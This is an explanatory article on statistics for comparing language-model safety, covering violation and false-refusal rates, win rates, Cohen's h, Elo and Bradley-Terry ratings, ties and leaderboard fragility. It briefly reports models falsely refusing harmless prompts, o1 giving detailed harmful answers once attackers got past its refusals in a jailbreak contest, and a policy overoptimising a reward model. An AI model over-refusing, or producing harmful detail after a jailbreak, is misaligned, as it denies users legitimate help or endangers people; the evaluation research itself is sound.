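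Llama 2's chat models had similar or lower violation rates than rival models. Readers could interpret this result without knowing which rival's response a rater had seen beside each one, but it still depended on Meta's prompts and guidelines, and Meta warned readers about both.

The violation rate alone is not enough to compare models. Falcon, another open model, had about the same violation rate as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but a much lower average mark. Meta's researchers found that Falcon usually wrote only one or two sentences, which left little room for unsafe content or help, so many of its responses received a 3. Falcon did particularly well on single messages but much worse in longer conversations.

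A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero. Meta therefore also measured false refusals, in which a model refuses a legitimate request because of a misplaced safety concern. These were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports violation and false refusal rates together. On Meta's internal tests, its 405-billion-parameter model had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model, but it also had more false refusals.

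Meta also had an absolute measure for live red teaming, which has no fixed set of prompts. Meta counted the violation-triggering prompts each expert could create per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attacks and fixes, so the time an expert needed to find a working attack rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours.

### Severity

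Suppose policy A is 1 unit less harmful than policy B on 90 prompts and 100 units more harmful on another 10. Raters who always pick the less harmful response give A a win rate of 90%. But A does 90 units less harm where it wins and 1,000 units more where it loses, so in total it does 910 units more harm than B.

This happens because a comparison records which response is worse but not by how much. The winner does more harm overall if its losses are, on average, larger than its wins by a factor greater than its ratio of wins to losses. That ratio is 9 at a 90% win rate, but less than 1.9 at GPT-5's 65.1%. Researchers can't simply add up the real totals because there is no agreed unit of harm, but few people would need one to judge that working instructions for a nerve agent are worse than an insult.

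There is no sign that GPT-5's win over o3 hid a problem of this kind. In the separate human evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5's responses received the lowest safety grade half as often as o3's. Their training method also accounts for severity by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score between 0 and 1, so a severe violation earns no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline one keeps part of its reward.

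Red teamers preferred o1 to GPT-4o on safety, but o1 did worse in part of a public contest in which people tried to break the models' safeguards. About 6% of attempts to obtain harmful text from o1 succeeded, against roughly 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reviewed the data and found that o1 wrote longer and more detailed responses once an attacker had got past its refusals, so more of them were severe enough to count as violations. The contest had different participants and an automated test for success, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, win rates are bad at detecting when a model fails less often but more severely.

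Violation rates have a milder form of the same weakness. Llama 2's evaluation counted severe and mild violations equally. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of sexual content. Researchers then read the outputs and judged that the violations were mild, which they could not have determined from the rate alone.

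*Preference learning made easy* (2025) defends win rates mathematically. It requires an evaluation to give a higher score whenever people are more likely to prefer a response, and proves that only a form of win rate can do this, although the evaluator may first stretch or compress the preference probabilities. The result is useful if the aim is to satisfy preferences, but it doesn't help with measuring severity. Raters who are certain that one response is slightly worse and raters who are certain that it is catastrophic both produce a preference probability of 1, so stretching or compressing the probabilities can't distinguish the two cases.

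### The attack-planning test in the GPT-5 system card

These distinctions apply to the violent-attack test in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. OpenAI asked 25 expert red teamers to find out how useful gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, would be to someone planning a violent attack.

They questioned gpt-5-thinking and o3 in parallel, with both models anonymised, about the physical security of sensitive places and people, making and using deadly weapons, and other information a motivated attacker might collect. They often posed as authority figures or claimed a legitimate safety need. They compared the models' responses throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end.

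OpenAI then normalised the judgments by conversation and user. It gives no formula, but this usually stops long conversations and prolific raters from dominating the result. Suppose one red teamer makes 200 comparisons and favours gpt-5-thinking in 80% of them, while another makes 20 and splits them evenly. Pooling the comparisons gives gpt-5-thinking a win rate of 77%, whereas weighting each person equally gives 65%.

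The resulting win rate of 65.1% has a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%, which may be too narrow if the calculation treated repeated judgments by the same people as independent. OpenAI also reports a Cohen's h of 0.61, an effect size it describes as large.

OpenAI attributes the win rate to GPT-5's safe-completion training and to a difference in detail between the two models' responses. That difference could mean that o3 gave usable plans and gpt-5-thinking gave only generalities, which would be a major improvement, or that both gave usable plans and o3's were longer. The win rate is the same in either case, and OpenAI published no violation rate for these conversations to show which was more common.

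### Cohen's h

Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions after a transformation:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change can matter as much as a larger one in the middle. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, lists pairs of proportions with an h of about 0.20, including 5% and 10%, 40% and 50%, and 90% and 95%. He suggested treating 0.20 as small, 0.50 as medium and 0.80 as large, and acknowledged that he had set these benchmarks subjectively.

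OpenAI doesn't show how it calculated 0.61, but the figure can be reproduced from the published percentages. With p₁ = 0.651 and p₂ = 0.349, the formula gives 1.878 − 1.264, or 0.61. OpenAI therefore appears to have compared gpt-5-thinking's share of the wins with o3's. By Cohen's benchmarks, 0.61 is a little above a medium effect and well below a large one.

The choice of proportions is a bigger problem than the label. Cohen defined h for two independent proportions, such as the violation rates of two models on separate sets of prompts. The shares 65.1% and 34.9% are not independent, because each win for one model is a loss for the other, so subtracting one from the other counts the same advantage twice.

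The natural baseline for a win rate is an even split. *Effect Sizes for common designs*, a teaching handout, gives a version of h that compares one proportion with a constant and keeps the same benchmarks. With a constant of 0.5, gpt-5-thinking's h is 1.878 − 1.571, or about 0.31, which is between small and medium. Cohen had a simpler measure for this situation, g, which is the proportion minus 0.5. He set its benchmarks at 0.05 (small), 0.15 (medium) and 0.25 (large). For gpt-5-thinking, g is 0.151, almost exactly medium. Cohen intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could probably see with the naked eye.

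The same check explains an odd difference between two of OpenAI's system cards. For o1 against GPT-4o, OpenAI published an h of 0.319, about half the value for GPT-5. The table shows the same calculations for both results, with o1's ties split evenly.

| | gpt-5-thinking over o3 | o1 over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| h as OpenAI published it | 0.61 | 0.319 |
| h, winner's share against loser's | 0.61 | 0.64 |
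| h, winner's share against an even split | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| g | 0.15 | 0.16 |

OpenAI seems to have compared o1's win rate with an even split and gpt-5-thinking's win rate with its opponent's. The two effects are almost equal when calculated with the same formula, although the reported figures make one look twice as large as the other.

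## Turning win rates into Elo-style ratings

A win rate compares two policies, so comparing ten policies takes a table of 45 win rates. Such a table is hard to read and usually incomplete, because few researchers can afford human comparisons for every pair. Ratings reduce the table to one number per policy, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one policy will beat the other. Chess has used such ratings, named after their inventor Arpad Elo, for over 60 years. Language-model researchers borrowed his scale, but many now calculate the ratings with an older statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

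### From odds to rating points

The Bradley-Terry model gives each policy i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Call this probability p. Dividing it by the probability of a loss, 1 − p, gives the odds of a win, which come to e^(θ_i − θ_j). The logarithm of the odds is therefore just the difference in strengths:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ_i − θ_j

Strengths tend to be small numbers such as 0.4, so the Elo scale multiplies them by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7. In rating points, the difference becomes

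R_i − R_j = 400 log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The formula p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)) converts ratings back to model i's win rate against model j. Bai and colleagues print it without the minus sign, so the difference in their version must be the opponent's lead.

| Win rate | Odds | Difference in strength | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 0.20 | 35 |
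| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 65.1% | 1.87 to 1 | 0.62 | 108 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |

GPT-5's 65.1% win rate over o3 on attack planning therefore converts to a lead of 108 Elo points. OpenAI did not state how it counted ties, which could have distorted this figure.

The same change in win rate changes the rating gap more when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 70 points to the gap, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 417. A policy that loses 10 of 1,000 comparisons leads its opponent by 798 points, and losing 5 instead would add another 121. The size of a very large rating gap can therefore depend on a handful of responses.

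Elo-style ratings assume that when people judge policies, the odds of winning multiply along a chain, so rating differences add. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A is rated 382 points above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Real policies can violate this assumption, and can even form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

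### Why the zero point is arbitrary

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every policy's rating changes no prediction, and whoever builds the scale can choose where to put zero. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of language models as judges, centres its ratings on 1,500. Kundu and colleagues plotted helpfulness against harmlessness and put their starting model at zero on both axes. On such a plot, a model at 100 on both axes has the same odds of being preferred to the starting model for helpfulness as for harmlessness, but the equal ratings don't mean that it is equally helpful and harmless.

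A rating of 1,200 on one leaderboard has no fixed relation to 1,200 on another. To put models on a common scale, researchers need a chain of comparisons that connects them. In OpenAI's two published tests, GPT-5's reasoning version led o3 by 108 points, and o1 led GPT-4o by about 112 with ties split evenly. The tests had no model in common, so researchers can't use these figures to rank GPT-5 against o1.

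The multiplier needs checking too, because it affects the odds that a rating gap implies. Arena, the company that grew out of the public voting site Chatbot Arena, describes multiplying its strengths by 400 and adding 1,000. It calls this "purely cosmetic", and any positive multiplier gives the same rankings. However, a 400-point lead then means odds of 10 to 1 only if the strengths are base-10 logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, as in the formulas above, it means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

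### Fitting three policies at once

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model: S, with safe-completion training; R, with refusal training; and H, trained only to be helpful. Raters compare each pair 100 times and choose the safer response each time, without ties. S beats H 80 times, S beats R 60 times and R beats H 70 times.

Taken separately, these results put S 241 points above H, S 70 above R, and R 147 above H. The last two gaps add up to about 218, not 241, so no three ratings can reproduce all the results exactly. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

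Since only differences matter, H can have a strength of zero. Let a = e^θ_S and b = e^θ_R. The probability that S beats H is then a / (a + 1), and the probability that S beats R is a / (a + b). Multiplying the probabilities of all 300 outcomes gives the likelihood:

L = [a/(a+1)]^80 [1/(a+1)]^20 × [a/(a+b)]^60 [b/(a+b)]^40 × [b/(b+1)]^70 [1/(b+1)]^30

Collecting the terms makes it simpler:

L = a^140 b^110 / [(a+1)(a+b)(b+1)]^100

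The exponents 140 and 110 are the total wins of S and R. At the maximum, the derivatives of ln L are zero, which gives two equations:

100a/(a+1) + 100a/(a+b) = 140

100b/(b+1) + 100b/(a+b) = 110

The left side of each equation is the number of wins the model predicts for a policy, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A computer finds the solution, a ≈ 3.79 and b ≈ 2.43, in a few steps. On the Elo scale, S is at 231, R at 155 and H at 0.

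| Pair | Observed win rate | Gap from this pair alone | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S over H | 80% | 241 | 231 | 79% |
| S over R | 60% | 70 | 77 | 61% |
| R over H | 70% | 147 | 155 | 71% |

(The gap between S and R is 77 before the ratings are rounded.)

The fitted gap between S and H is smaller than the 241 points implied by their direct comparisons because the fit also uses their comparisons with R, which imply a gap of 218. The fitted value is close to a weighted average of the two, with about 59% of the weight on the direct comparisons. The indirect estimate gets less weight because it combines the chance errors of two sets of comparisons. If the raters had compared S with H 1,000 times and S had still won 80%, the fitted gap would have been about 239.

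When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the ratings depend only on each policy's total wins. Suppose S had beaten H 70 times instead of 80 and R 70 times instead of 60, while R had beaten H 80 times. The totals would still be 140 for S, 110 for R and 50 for H, so the ratings would not change, but every predicted win rate would be off by about nine percentage points. Readers can detect this only by comparing the predictions with the observed win rates, which is a good reason to publish both.

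The method gives no finite rating to a policy that never loses. If S had won all 200 of its comparisons, raising its strength would always increase the likelihood. This could easily happen in a safety test where one policy is far more careful than the rest. *From Uncertain Judgments* keeps every rating finite by subtracting a small penalty from the log-likelihood, 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths. The size of the penalty partly determines how far ahead an unbeaten policy appears to be.

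Standard software can do the calculation as a logistic regression. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, describes coding each comparison with a 1 for one policy, a −1 for its opponent and a 0 for all the others. The regression then finds the strengths that best predict which policy won.

### Updating one game at a time

Chess needed a simpler procedure because players are spread around the world, and their strength changes. After each game, the original Elo system changes player A's rating to

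R_A′ = R_A + K (s − E_A)

Here s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E_A is A's win probability, calculated from the two ratings before the game. The step size K sets how far one result can move a rating. If K is 32 and the players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

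Each update moves the ratings in the direction that makes the latest result more probable under the same Bradley-Terry formula. The joint fit adjusts the ratings until they best match all the games together, whereas the sequential method takes one step per game. Arena points out that this kind of sequential score "never converges". Even if two policies never change, the gap between their sequential ratings keeps fluctuating around its true value, with a standard deviation of roughly √(174K) points that more votes can't reduce. This is about 75 points when K is 32. Chatbot Arena's early code, reproduced in the blog series *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), used a K of 4, which lowers the standard deviation to about 26 points.

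The result also depends on the order of the games. Suppose policies A and B start with equal ratings and each wins ten of their twenty comparisons. With K set to 32, if A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead. Reversing the order puts A ahead by the same amount. The joint fit rates them equal in both cases. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* describes substantial shifts in Chatbot Arena's ratings when the site recalculated them from its own votes in reverse order.

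Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for a chess player who has been improving. A language model with frozen weights doesn't change between votes, so the order of the votes carries no information about it. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the group that then ran the site, gave this as one reason for changing to the joint fit. The other reason was that the site held every vote in one place and didn't need a method that players could apply separately.

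This argument holds only if each policy is fixed. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4 and separated them when it adopted the joint fit. The March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. LMSYS considered three explanations: visitors really preferred the older version, the visitors had changed, or the older version had never faced the newest competitors. To test these explanations, it put the older version back on the site, and the model's performance held up over 1,000 new votes. Developers can also change a hosted model without notice, in which case a single rating averages over two policies.

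Red teamers who learn better attacks during a live safety test will make the models they test later look worse. Neither the joint fit nor the sequential method corrects for this, and the sequential method would record the red teamers' progress as a decline in the models. The best remedy is to test all the models in every phase of the project.

### How much order and step size matter

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of game order and K. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models with a fixed probability that the better one would win. They then shuffled the same results into up to 10,000 orders, starting both models at 1,400 each time. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, its rating was stable. At win rates close to 50%, the two ratings crossed repeatedly within a single order, but averaging over 100 orders was enough to stabilize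 them.

The study also varied K from 1 to 64. When ratings were computed from a single order of the comparisons, a high K made the ranking of similar models much less reliable and sometimes put the worse model first. When ratings were averaged over at least 100 orders, a high K helped because the ratings had time to reach the right distance from each other.

A low K has a different weakness, which appeared when Boubdir and colleagues simulated three models. A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never played C. With K at 1 and ratings averaged over 100 orders of the games, C was rated 1,361 and B 1,343, so the weaker model ranked higher. Averaging had reduced the standard errors to about half a point by removing the noise from the order of the games, but it had not corrected the ranking. With K at 16, B was rated about 8 points above C.

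The likely reason is that C's results give no direct information about A. C had nearly matched B, which was losing heavily to A, so C's rating should have fallen along with B's. Because each update was tiny, the games ended before the ratings had moved far enough. A joint fit to exactly these win rates puts B 7 points above C. Boubdir and colleagues concluded that a model's rating may violate the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. In this simulation, however, the updating method caused the failure, since a consistent set of strengths fitted the probabilities they had chosen.

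Human judgments on 400 prompts, excluding ties, showed a similar pattern. One Flan-T5 model beat a smaller one by 64% to 36%, and their ratings hardly depended on K or the order of the comparisons. Two Dolly models were nearly level, at 51% to 49%, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single order. Comparisons between successive rounds of safety tuning may well be this close.

Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 100 orders, with a smaller K for similar models and a larger one for models that are far apart. This is sensible advice for sequential ratings, but choosing K this way requires some idea of the gap before measuring it. The joint fit has no K and ignores order, so it avoids both decisions. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also replaced the sequential update with maximum likelihood because the rankings were unstable, and they criticised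 existing ratings for ignoring differences in ability between annotators.

### What voting sites do now

Chatbot Arena moved to the joint fit in stages. LMSYS first looked for a value of K that would keep ratings stable and still let new models rise quickly. It then shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders, much as Boubdir and colleagues advise. In December 2023 it adopted the Bradley-Terry fit, which produced very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking. The new fit was simpler to calculate. It also estimated uncertainty better, because the shuffled ratings had included the instability of the sequential method.

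Other evaluators have since adopted the joint fit. *SciArena* (2025), a site where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature, uses it because sequential ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons. Scale AI's *Methodology* describes the same approach for comparisons by the company's own evaluators. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which compares image and video generators, suggests that sequential ratings suit competitions in which a player has fewer than 100 games a year.

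Arena's 2026 fit is more elaborate than the three-policy example. New models have fewer votes than old ones, so in July 2025 Arena began weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to how often that match-up appears, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, uneven vote counts would affect only the precision of the ratings. When it's wrong, the ratings are a compromise between match-ups, and the most frequent ones have the most influence. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also requires at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists a model.

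Arena can also add terms for things other than the models' strengths. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these chats favoured the response on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. For each bias, Arena added a term to the log-odds:

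ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ_A − θ_B + γz

Here z indicates whether the condition applies, and the fit estimates the size of the bias, γ, together with the strengths. If undecided voters choose the left-hand response 55% of the time, the bias equals 35 rating points, and the fit can remove it from the ratings.

LMArena, as the company then called itself, published the code behind its leaderboards in December 2025, including a similar adjustment for style. This adjustment needs care in safety research. Removing the effect of length may be fair if raters simply like long answers, but in a test like OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 and o3 on attack planning, it could also remove some of the difference in dangerous detail that the test was meant to measure.

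Arena's extended version of the model suits red teaming better. Each side in a contest can have several components, whose strengths add up. In the RedTeam Arena project, the company used the sequential form to rate models, target phrases and players together. A model that faces skilled attackers therefore doesn't have to be rated lower than an equally robust model that faces beginners. Separating attacker skill from model robustness requires attackers who have tried several models.

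### Adding ties to the likelihood

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) notes that most leaderboards therefore count a tie as half a win for each policy, which pulls their ratings together. This is reasonable if a tie means the policies are equally good, but in a safety test it may only mean that the prompt was too easy to make either one fail.

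Two extensions of the rating model give ties their own probability, so the likelihood has terms for wins, losses and ties. Each extension adds one parameter to estimate, which reflects how readily raters call a tie.

The Rao-Kupper model adds a threshold, η. A rater declares a tie unless the difference they perceive between the responses is larger than η. If δ is the difference in strengths, the probability of a win is 1 / (1 + e^−(δ − η)), and the probability of a loss is 1 / (1 + e^(δ + η)). The remaining probability is the probability of a tie.

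The Davidson model instead makes the chance of a tie depend on the geometric mean of the two policies' strengths. With a = e^θ_A and b = e^θ_B, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

a : b : ν√(ab)

A larger ν means more ties. For any given ν, ties are most likely when the two policies are equally strong. Ties don't affect the odds of a win against a loss, which remain a to b. With only two policies, the Davidson rating gap is therefore the same as if the researchers had dropped the ties. With more policies, ties can affect the fitted strengths.

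The choice of method makes little difference when ties are uncommon but a large difference when almost every comparison is a tie. The table shows the results of applying each method to two records from the earlier discussion of win rates.

| Method | 50 wins, 20 ties, 30 losses | 16 wins, 975 ties, 9 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 70 points | 2 points |
| Drop ties | 89 points | 100 points |
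| Davidson | 89 points | 100 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 74 points | 51 points |

In the second record, the same 1,000 judgments put one policy 2, 51 or 100 points ahead, depending on the method. Rao-Kupper gives about half the Davidson gap because it requires the rater to pass a high threshold for either a win or a loss, so a small difference in strength affects the ratio of wins to losses twice as much as it does under Davidson. Data from one pair can't show which method is right, because both tie models can reproduce the three counts exactly. When ties are this common, the counts are more informative than any rating.

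### From reward-model scores to ratings

The preference models that developers use in training, also called reward models, rest on the same formula. For two responses with scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that people will choose A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A difference in preference-model score is therefore a difference in log-odds, like a difference in Bradley-Terry strength. One unit of score corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, a win rate of 73% and about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues give this conversion and describe win rates, Elo ratings and preference-model scores as conceptually interchangeable. They use Elo for people's actual choices and leave preference-model scores on their original scale so that readers don't confuse the two.

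The conversion works only if the preference model predicts human choices accurately. Bai and colleagues checked this by measuring how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response at different sizes of score difference. A model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, so 174 points per unit would slightly understate the real gap.

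Training can also push preference model scores beyond the range where they predict human preferences. Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy to score highly on one model and used the other as a check. The two models gave similar average scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher ones. A developer who converted those higher scores into Elo points would have reported progress that the second model's scores didn't support.

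Even with perfect calibration, the conversion is exact only for a single pair of responses. Suppose policy A scores 4 units higher than policy B on half the prompts and 2 units lower on the other half. Its average lead is 1 unit, which converts to 174 Elo points and a 73% win rate. But A would win 98% of the comparisons on the first half and 12% on the second, or 55% overall, which converts to a lead of only 35 points. Large score differences raise the average without adding many wins, because a win rate can't go above 100%.

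Arena's AutoEval system, which went live on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, avoids this error by converting scores to probabilities before combining them. A reward model trained on millions of human votes scores a new model's response and a rival's response to the same prompt. Arena turns the difference between the scores into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one response and 0.3 for the other, and enters it into the usual rating fit alongside human votes for other models. The likelihood can use a vote of 0.7 just as it uses 0.5 for a tie.

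Arena tested the system on models released after its training data ended in April 2026. The automated ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. It also identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when their true gap was more than 10 points, which corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. These results apply to the general preferences of Arena's visitors. A developer who wanted automated safety ratings would need a reward model trained on judgments of safety, and would have to recheck it whenever a new kind of attack or refusal appeared.

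## When a single rating misorders the models

Ratings can rank the wrong policy first even when every rater votes honestly and the arithmetic is correct. A single rating per policy works only if majority preferences never form a cycle, every pairing uses the same mix of prompts and raters, and the votes used to fit the ratings are a fair sample of the votes people would cast. Published data violate all three conditions, though some of the violations are too small to matter.

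### Preferences that run in a circle

Take three policies: R refuses risky requests, S gives safe partial answers, and H complies. Three equally large groups of raters compare them.

| Group | Order of preference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, S, H | Wants as little risk as possible |
| 2 | S, H, R | Wants help within limits and dislikes refusals most |
| 3 | H, R, S | Wants a full answer or a plain no, and finds partial answers evasive |

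Groups 1 and 3 prefer R to S, groups 1 and 2 prefer S to H, and groups 2 and 3 prefer H to R. With 100 comparisons per pair, R beats S, S beats H, and H beats R, each by 67 to 33. Every policy has 100 wins and 100 losses, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split in every pairing. Every rater has a firm and consistent order, but someone who saw only the ratings would think that raters could hardly tell the policies apart.

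A majority of raters can prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. If three raters each rank three options at random, the majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to derive a lower bound on the chance of at least one cycle among many options. With 30 options, the bound is about 44%. Real raters agree more than random rankings do, so cycles should be rarer in practice, but they still become more likely as more models are compared.

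The fit can also misorder policies when there is no cycle. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that a model can beat every other model and still not come first in a Bradley-Terry ranking. For example, if each pair is compared 100 times, S might beat R 55 times and H 60 times, while R beats H 90 times. S wins both its pairings, but R comes first because its large margin over H, the weakest policy, brings its total to 135 wins, against 115 for S. The fit puts R about 51 points above S and predicts that R will win 57% of their comparisons, although R won 45%.

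### Cycles in human votes and automated judgments

Cycles occur in human votes, mostly among closely matched models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined seven sets of human preferences covering text, images, video, vision and search. In all seven, one model beat every other, but four also contained a cycle among lower-ranked models.

In one of the image sets, model B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52%, and C beat B 51%. Even with 1,000 votes per pair, chance would typically move each figure by about 1.6 points, so this cycle may not be real. Chance errors also cast doubt on the study's finding that all seven sets violated strong transitivity. This rule, which the Bradley-Terry model implies, requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate over C is at least as high as both A's over B and B's over C. Chance errors alone will break such an exact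 rule somewhere in most tables of win rates.

In the Chatbot Arena votes, the cycle involved three weak models from 2023: gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat chatglm-6b, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) had already found this cycle in 33,000 votes on 20 models, apparently from the same release of data, so the later result isn't independent confirmation. Apart from the cycle, the voting rules it tried gave mostly the same order as the site's Elo ratings. This suggests that cycles seldom affect which model ranks first in general chat. Safety comparisons could be worse, because raters who disagree about whether a refusal is good or bad are the kind of groups that produce a cycle.

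Automated judges produce cycles on individual prompts, and weaker judges produce many more. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 4% to 8% of the prompts, most often when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, regardless of how much the models differed in quality. Position bias caused some of the intransitivity.

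When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair of responses in both orders and averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. But the ranking still changed with the baseline, the fixed opponent that many automated tests compare every model against. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. A safety test that reports only win rates against last year's model also relies on a single baseline, so it has the same weakness.

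A judge can make inconsistent choices without choosing at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model's cycles can come from mixing several coherent orderings, like those of the three groups of raters. People can also create a cycle by changing criteria between pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built artificial cycles this way, for instance with A preferred to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. Its examples show how such cycles can arise, but not how often raters produce them.

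### The mix of prompts and raters

If model R beats model H on 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones, its overall win rate is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), where q is the share of harmful prompts. This rate passes 50% when q exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

| Harmful prompts | R's overall win rate | R's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | −173 |
| 30% | 41% | −63 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 62% | 85 |
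| 90% | 83% | 275 |

The two policies behave identically in every row. A single rating therefore reflects an implicit decision about how much help on benign prompts to give up for safety on harmful ones. Whoever assembled the prompts made that decision, perhaps unintentionally.

This is the main reason Anthropic's researchers plotted helpfulness and harmlessness ratings on separate axes. In the example, R leads by 382 points on harmful prompts and trails by 241 on benign ones. A company building a homework helper and one building a tool for professional chemists can reasonably choose different policies from the same two numbers. The problem remains within each axis, because a harmlessness rating still depends on the balance between, say, prompts about insults and prompts about weapons.

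A changing mix of prompts distorts rankings more when models leave the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models on two kinds of task, with comparisons coming mostly from one task in the first phase and mostly from the other in the second. Removing one model between the phases changed the final order of all four, because its record reflected only the earlier mix. The mix has shifted on Chatbot Arena, where the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A safety team would face the same problem if it retired an old model shortly before its red teamers discovered a new kind of attack.

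Language also appears to separate groups of voters. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted rankings to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes and 19,000 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The overall ranking assigned the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes.

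Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A predicted 70% chance of winning requires a rating gap of 147 points, and Arena matches similar models, so confident predictions would be rare even if all voters had the same tastes. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair. But 80% of votes cancel whenever a pair splits 60 to 40, whether the voters belong to rival groups or simply see a small difference. Their rankings by language fitted the votes far better, but they tested each ranking on the same votes used to create it, and some groups had as few as 50. A ranking of 52 models can match many chance results in so few votes. The reversals by language are plausible, but they would probably be smaller in new votes.

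Even exact win rates for every pair can't show how raters divide. If half of them rank the policies R, S, H and the other half H, S, R, every win rate is 50%, as it would be if everyone chose at random. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which two different populations produce identical win rates and therefore the same Bradley-Terry ranking. Researchers need to know which votes came from the same person to tell the two populations apart.

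### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change a ranking. Trying every set of deletions would take too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

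| Votes | Deleted to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, automated judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, automated judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these votes moved that version above another version of GPT-4. Upsets have this much influence because the fit, like an Elo update, gives more weight to less probable results. A loss to an equal opponent has a weight of 0.5, while a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time has a weight of 0.95.

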